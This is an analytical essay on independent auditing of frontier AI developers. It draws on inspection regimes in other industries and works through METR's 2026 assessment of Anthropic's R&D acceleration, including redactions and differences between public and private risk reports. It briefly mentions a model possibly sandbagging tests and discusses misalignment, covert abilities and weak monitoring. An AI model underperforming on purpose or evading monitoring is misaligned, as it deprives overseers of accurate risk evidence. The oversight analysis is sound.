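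Each company promised to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The assessor would examine whether the company's controls work as intended, which is a better test than whether the company followed its paperwork. The assessor could also report to the board committee, which sits above management. But the pledge does not specify who pays the assessor or whether the public sees any findings. A confidential review by a consultancy of Corvane's choice would satisfy it. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive called the accord only "a start".

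### Inspectors a company cannot send home

Some other industries must already give inspectors access by law. Nuclear plants in the United States, for example, must give resident inspectors an office and immediate access to the site. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. Plants pay for the inspections through fees to the regulator, but they don't choose the inspectors or set the fees. A similar ban on warnings at AI companies would stop Corvane's managers from moving a sensitive discussion when the evaluators arrive.

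Meat inspectors have even more leverage, because a slaughterhouse has to stop work without them. Legislators could not easily copy this for AI, since research goes on day and night in many places. They could instead apply the rule to a single step. For example, a resident evaluator might have to sign a statement confirming full access before Corvane uses a new model internally on a large scale. The evaluator would not have to approve the model, so the rule would not give a small team control over the company's business.

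Large American banks have teams of examiners on site, and corruptly obstructing an examination is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of five years. The prospect of prison worries managers more than a fine that the company pays. Even so, about 65 federal examiners were working at JPMorgan in 2012 when traders in its London office lost around $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had stopped sending the examiners some routine reports on the trades and that they had been slow to ask for them. A legal right to documents therefore does little for evaluators unless they notice when documents are missing.

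A regulator can also hesitate to use its powers. In 2001 the US nuclear regulator suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio but let it run for several weeks past the date its staff had wanted for an inspection. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The regulator's inspector general concluded that concern for the owner's finances had strongly influenced the delay. The regulator had two resident inspectors at the plant, but they had missed the corrosion. An AI safety evaluator who finds a serious problem should be able to publish it even if the regulator decides to wait.

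### Boeing's delegated certification

American aviation law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate safety checks to manufacturers. Boeing employees approved much of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents reported possible undue pressure.

The aircraft had a system called MCAS that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. During development, Boeing made it much more powerful and let it act at low speeds. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the change. The system contributed to crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

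Delegation has an advantage, because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could never hire enough people to replace them. AI regulators will also be tempted to delegate, especially a European unit with 36 staff. They can use a developer's test results as evidence, but the developer's employees should not make the final judgment. An assessor must also hear about changes directly. If Corvane gives its agents new permissions after an audit, Larch should not have to rely on a summary from Corvane's management to find out.

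After the crashes, Congress made it illegal for Boeing's supervisors to interfere with employees who do the FAA's work. An AI law should punish managers who pressure an evaluator, hide records or retaliate against a colleague who answers the evaluator's questions. Neither SB 315 nor SB 53 lists outside evaluators among the people who may receive a protected report.

### When a developer withholds the evidence

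When evidence is missing, an auditor who can only pass or fail a company may pass it on the evidence available, because failing it without proof seems unfair. The company then does better by hiding a damaging log than by handing it over. Kalkar and colleagues therefore argue that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid finding. The auditor's report would list separately what passed, what failed and what could not be assessed because information was missing.

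Suppose a law requires Larch to check ten of Corvane's safety claims. Corvane supplies good evidence for seven and refuses to provide logs for the other three. If Larch reports only on the claims it could check, Corvane gets a perfect score. Under the proposed rule, Larch reports seven passes and three findings of insufficient evidence.

A finding of insufficient evidence also has to cost the company something. If that finding costs Corvane $2 million and failing a claim costs it $10 million, Corvane saves $8 million by hiding a bad log. The two should therefore have the same consequences once a deadline for supplying the evidence has passed. A developer would then gain nothing by hiding bad logs and could still share good ones without loss.

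Financial auditing already has a version of this rule. Auditors who cannot get enough evidence state that they have no opinion, and the SEC does not accept a listed company's annual accounts with such a statement. The company has to find the missing records or face penalties for filing late.

Some evidence is missing for innocent reasons. Corvane may never have collected it, or a supplier may hold it. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside software company for its data and could not give the state's auditors complete and timely records. In other cases no reliable test exists. METR noted in 2025 that its tests could not rule out that OpenAI's o3 model was deliberately underperforming. The report should give the reason for each gap. Corvane should face a penalty if it refuses to share a log, and a deadline to start keeping one if it never did.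 Where no reliable test exists, Corvane should not be fined, but it also should not claim to have passed.

Illinois auditors must report whether the developer "has substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. The law doesn't provide for a finding of insufficient evidence, though it doesn't forbid one. Legislators could add this option before the first audits in 2028.

### Will compulsory audits become paperwork?

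Critics of compulsory audits fear that companies will buy the cheapest report that satisfies the law. Auditors would check that each document exists, and few would ask whether the safeguards work. Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, list this "checkbox exercise" among the main dangers. A statute also takes years to amend, while AI tests can become obsolete in months. Malackowski and Malackowski add that Illinois has required audits before a profession exists to perform them, so the first auditors may copy their methods from accounting.

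The cheap audits in Gujarat are good evidence for this objection. In Illinois, the audit of a developer's compliance with its own framework could easily become just as cheap.

But voluntary assessments can be superficial too, and the companies that most need one can refuse it. It would be better to write a law that companies can't satisfy with paperwork alone. The law can specify the questions an audit must answer, such as how much staged sabotage the monitoring misses, and let the auditor choose the methods. An overseer that repeats a sample of the tests would catch auditors who never ran them. Lawmakers could let a technical body update the standards every year, with a public explanation of each change.

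A weak mandate could also displace better voluntary assessments. From 2028, Corvane could stop using Larch's team, hire a cheaper firm to review its documents, and truthfully announce that it had passed an independent audit required by law. Illinois could make this harder by requiring developers to disclose in the same announcement which other outside assessments they had ended that year, and why.

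## A worked check: METR's assessments of Anthropic in late 2026

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to measure how fast its research was moving. No law required Anthropic to do this. METR published the result on November 5, 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. It assessed whether AI is speeding up the development of better AI. If it is, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has built safeguards against them, and people who see only released models would notice late.

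METR disclosed enough about its work for an outsider to test its independence on money, staff, access, publication and escalation. Averaging the results would be misleading, because strength on one test doesn't make up for weakness on another. For example, an evaluator that refuses a company's money still can't show readers evidence that the company has removed.

### The estimate

METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's time. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used to train models, staff numbers and the use of AI.

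Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The last column of the table converts each estimate into months of progress at the old pace.

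| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period | Progress in 12 months, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of index scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 months (18 to 34) |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 months |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 possible | 24 months (16 to 36) |

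The confidence interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 was lower either because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

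METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. By that guess, if Anthropic's pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, though an evaluator looking for an alarming headline could have made much more of it.

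### Money

METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its assessments. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data. With $71 million in recent commitments, METR could probably have paid for the tokens itself, although Anthropic might not have let it process confidential data on anyone else's models.

METR passes this test, although it should publish the value of the tokens. Anthropic also chose its own assessor and can invite a different one next time.

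### Staff

The team member who was in job talks with Anthropic received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review that person's work. A reviewer can catch a wrong calculation much more easily than a question the team member should have asked in an interview but didn't. One member's choices also matter a great deal in a team equivalent to two and a half people.

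An American accountant in that position would have had to leave the audit. METR could probably have found a replacement, since its website names 25 technical staff. METR therefore did well on disclosure but fell short of the standard for financial auditors, even without counting the social ties between its staff and AI companies.

### Access

Anthropic gave METR far more information than an outside tester normally sees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a list of what METR received, including data on the main stages of training, the computing power each area used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) METR found the access better than it had expected.

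METR included Anthropic's unreleased models in its timeline, dating each from when most Anthropic employees could use it. This made a lasting change in pace look more plausible. The public models alone could support the argument that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz notes that the most recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

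METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and Anthropic did not offer them, so METR relied on scores that Anthropic had recorded. If Anthropic had given newer models more attempts at each question, for instance, some of the measured acceleration would not be real. METR could ask about this in interviews, but it could not rerun the tests. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems.

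Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion when the check ended. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, such as a lack of staff time, but a company that disliked the likely answer could have done the same thing. METR did tell the public that the check had been dropped.

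METR had enough access to reach a conclusion that no outsider could have reached, but Anthropic controlled the scope until the end. The project began a month before Anthropic pledged employee-like access, so later assessments may have better terms.

### Publication

METR alone decided its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information without METR's agreement, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether any finding depended significantly on them.

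METR kept its main conclusions, but Anthropic's cuts removed most of its best evidence. According to the notice at the top of the assessment, METR described every cut important to its conclusions, either in the text or in a table of what it could and could not discuss. Some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

According to Bot Mutiny, the material METR saw but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Algorithmic progress is improvement from better training methods rather than more computing power. The table below compares what METR published with what is missing.

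| Subject | In the public assessment | Missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in capabilities | Index estimates, with the interval and alternatives | Key intermediate measures |
| Algorithmic progress | The fact that METR saw estimates | The estimates |
| AI's share of the acceleration | About 80 percent overall | Figures for each stage of training |
| Bottlenecks | METR found no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year | The details |
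| Future models | The fact that METR saw forecasts | The forecasts |

The missing details on bottlenecks are probably the most serious loss. The doubling may fade if researchers soon run short of computing power or good ideas about what to try next; otherwise, progress may speed up again. Legislators deciding how urgently to act need to know which is more likely, and on this they have only METR's word. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

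Anthropic said the material was removed because it could help rivals speed up. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged on X that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. The company called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess" in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the letter in which it refused to give the missing material to a parliamentary committee.

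The reason is believable, because a rival that knew how much each of Anthropic's training methods had helped could copy the best ones. But the same reason could justify removing almost anything from this assessment, because METR was studying how fast Anthropic's research moves and why, and nearly every detailed answer would be useful to a competitor. No outsider decided whether a particular cut was necessary. Anthropic could have let a second evaluator or UK AISI read the full version and publish whether it agreed with METR, without giving anything away to rivals.

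METR therefore meets the test of controlling its own conclusions, but readers cannot check how it reached them. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would have liked fewer cuts but accepts them as necessary to get the report at all. He also backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### Comparing public and private evidence

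METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, so it could tell readers how much the public version differed. Anthropic's customers and investors could not find this out for themselves.

The first difference was in the reported speed-up from AI. The public version put it below double ("not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa quotes it), but METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Someone who read only the public sentence might reasonably have guessed 1.5. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had also lowered its confidence in the claim, because its tests were no longer registering improvements. Readers therefore knew that Anthropic was uncertain, but not that its best estimate was almost two.

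The line matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. Cotra (2026) sets out its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation by AI must be a plausible cause. A company that publicly reports "less than two" appears to be below the threshold, even if its private estimate is 1.97 with a wide margin of error. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

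The second difference concerned monitoring. In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues examined the part of the August report on misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its low estimate of this risk with several claims, including that:

- its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly;
- severe misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely to run through all of a model's behavior;
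- safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model were misaligned.

The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less weight on alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

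The models' limited abilities will stop being a reason for reassurance as models improve, and the November assessment suggests that this will happen sooner. If those limits would have kept the risk low for another year at the old pace of improvement, they would do so for only six months at twice that pace. After that, Anthropic would have to rely on its alignment training and safeguards, which the reviewers found less convincing.

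In both comparisons, the public version made Anthropic look better than the private one did. Two examples don't establish a pattern, and METR had reason to write about the differences it found most striking. Still, readers of a developer's risk report should allow for a similar gap if no outsider has compared the report with the private version.

Anthropic had more power over the October review than over the November assessment, because it could have vetoed the review. But it removed nothing from the review, which contained the harsher criticism, and removed a lot from the assessment. This fits its explanation that it removed material because it was worried about rivals. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, in what they called a "relatively lightweight" exercise, and may have had few commercial secrets to reveal.

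### Escalation

METR could publish its concerns and raise them with Anthropic, but it had no power to make the company act on them. Anthropic had written in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's work may have contributed to the change, but the timing alone isn't enough to establish that.

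METR has an audience among legislators. Its *Updates* page lists written testimony that its president, Chris Painter, gave to the US Senate in September about incidents involving AI agents. But METR's staff may comment only on the basis of public information, so it could not give a senator the missing evidence on bottlenecks. The November assessment had no announced procedure for sending a full copy to a government body, or for appealing to Anthropic's board when the company dropped the check on computing power. Escalation is the weakest of the five tests. Any action on METR's findings depends on Anthropic's goodwill and on public pressure.

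### Too few staff and no lasting authority?

The November assessment offers a way to test Gyges's criticism that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR had the equivalent of only two and a half people at Anthropic, compared with about 65 federal examiners at JPMorgan. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research involves about four times as much work as METR's assessment.

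How many people an assessment needs depends on the question. A small team can analyze benchmark scores that a company has already collected, but it would need many more people to establish that the records were complete or to test the unreleased models itself. METR mostly analyzed scores that Anthropic had already collected, so it had enough staff to estimate speed but not to audit everything Anthropic gave it. More staff would not have restored the missing evidence.

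Gyges makes a stronger case about authority. When Anthropic ended the check on computing power, METR could only record the decision. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions. It criticized them anyway, but an evaluator with fewer donors and a smaller reputation might not have.

### What a skeptical reader can conclude

A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish some of what METR published. Suppose a skeptic starts by assigning a 50 percent chance that Anthropic has captured METR. She guesses that a captured evaluator would call a report "far from adequate" one time in ten, and that an independent evaluator would do so six times in ten. After reading the October review, she should put the chance of capture at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or about 14 percent. METR's statement that the August report should have given the speed-up as "roughly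 two" would lower that chance further, as would its complaint in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

The headline estimate that Anthropic was moving twice as fast should change her mind much less, because Anthropic had reasons to welcome it, so a captured evaluator might have published it too. Investors about to buy shares may like to hear that a company is speeding up. Anthropic's chief executive had also called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration supports his argument. White wrote in the letter that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

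METR's own worries about losing control of AI could also have pushed the estimate up. But Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who works there, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR also published the alternatives that gave much lower figures. Both suggest the evidence changed the team's mind, though the team could still have misinterpreted it.

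So the skeptic can reasonably reject the idea that METR writes what Anthropic wants. She still has to trust METR's judgment on how much of the acceleration comes from AI and on whether anything will soon slow it down. An honest team of two or three people could be wrong about either, and outside experts who might notice a mistake cannot see the evidence.

If Anthropic publishes benchmark scores for the internal models that METR included, anyone can add them to the public data and recalculate the trend. The evidence on bottlenecks will stay hidden unless Anthropic chooses to release it. A future contract could make commercial redactions expire, for example 12 months after publication. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, its training secrets should also go out of date sooner.
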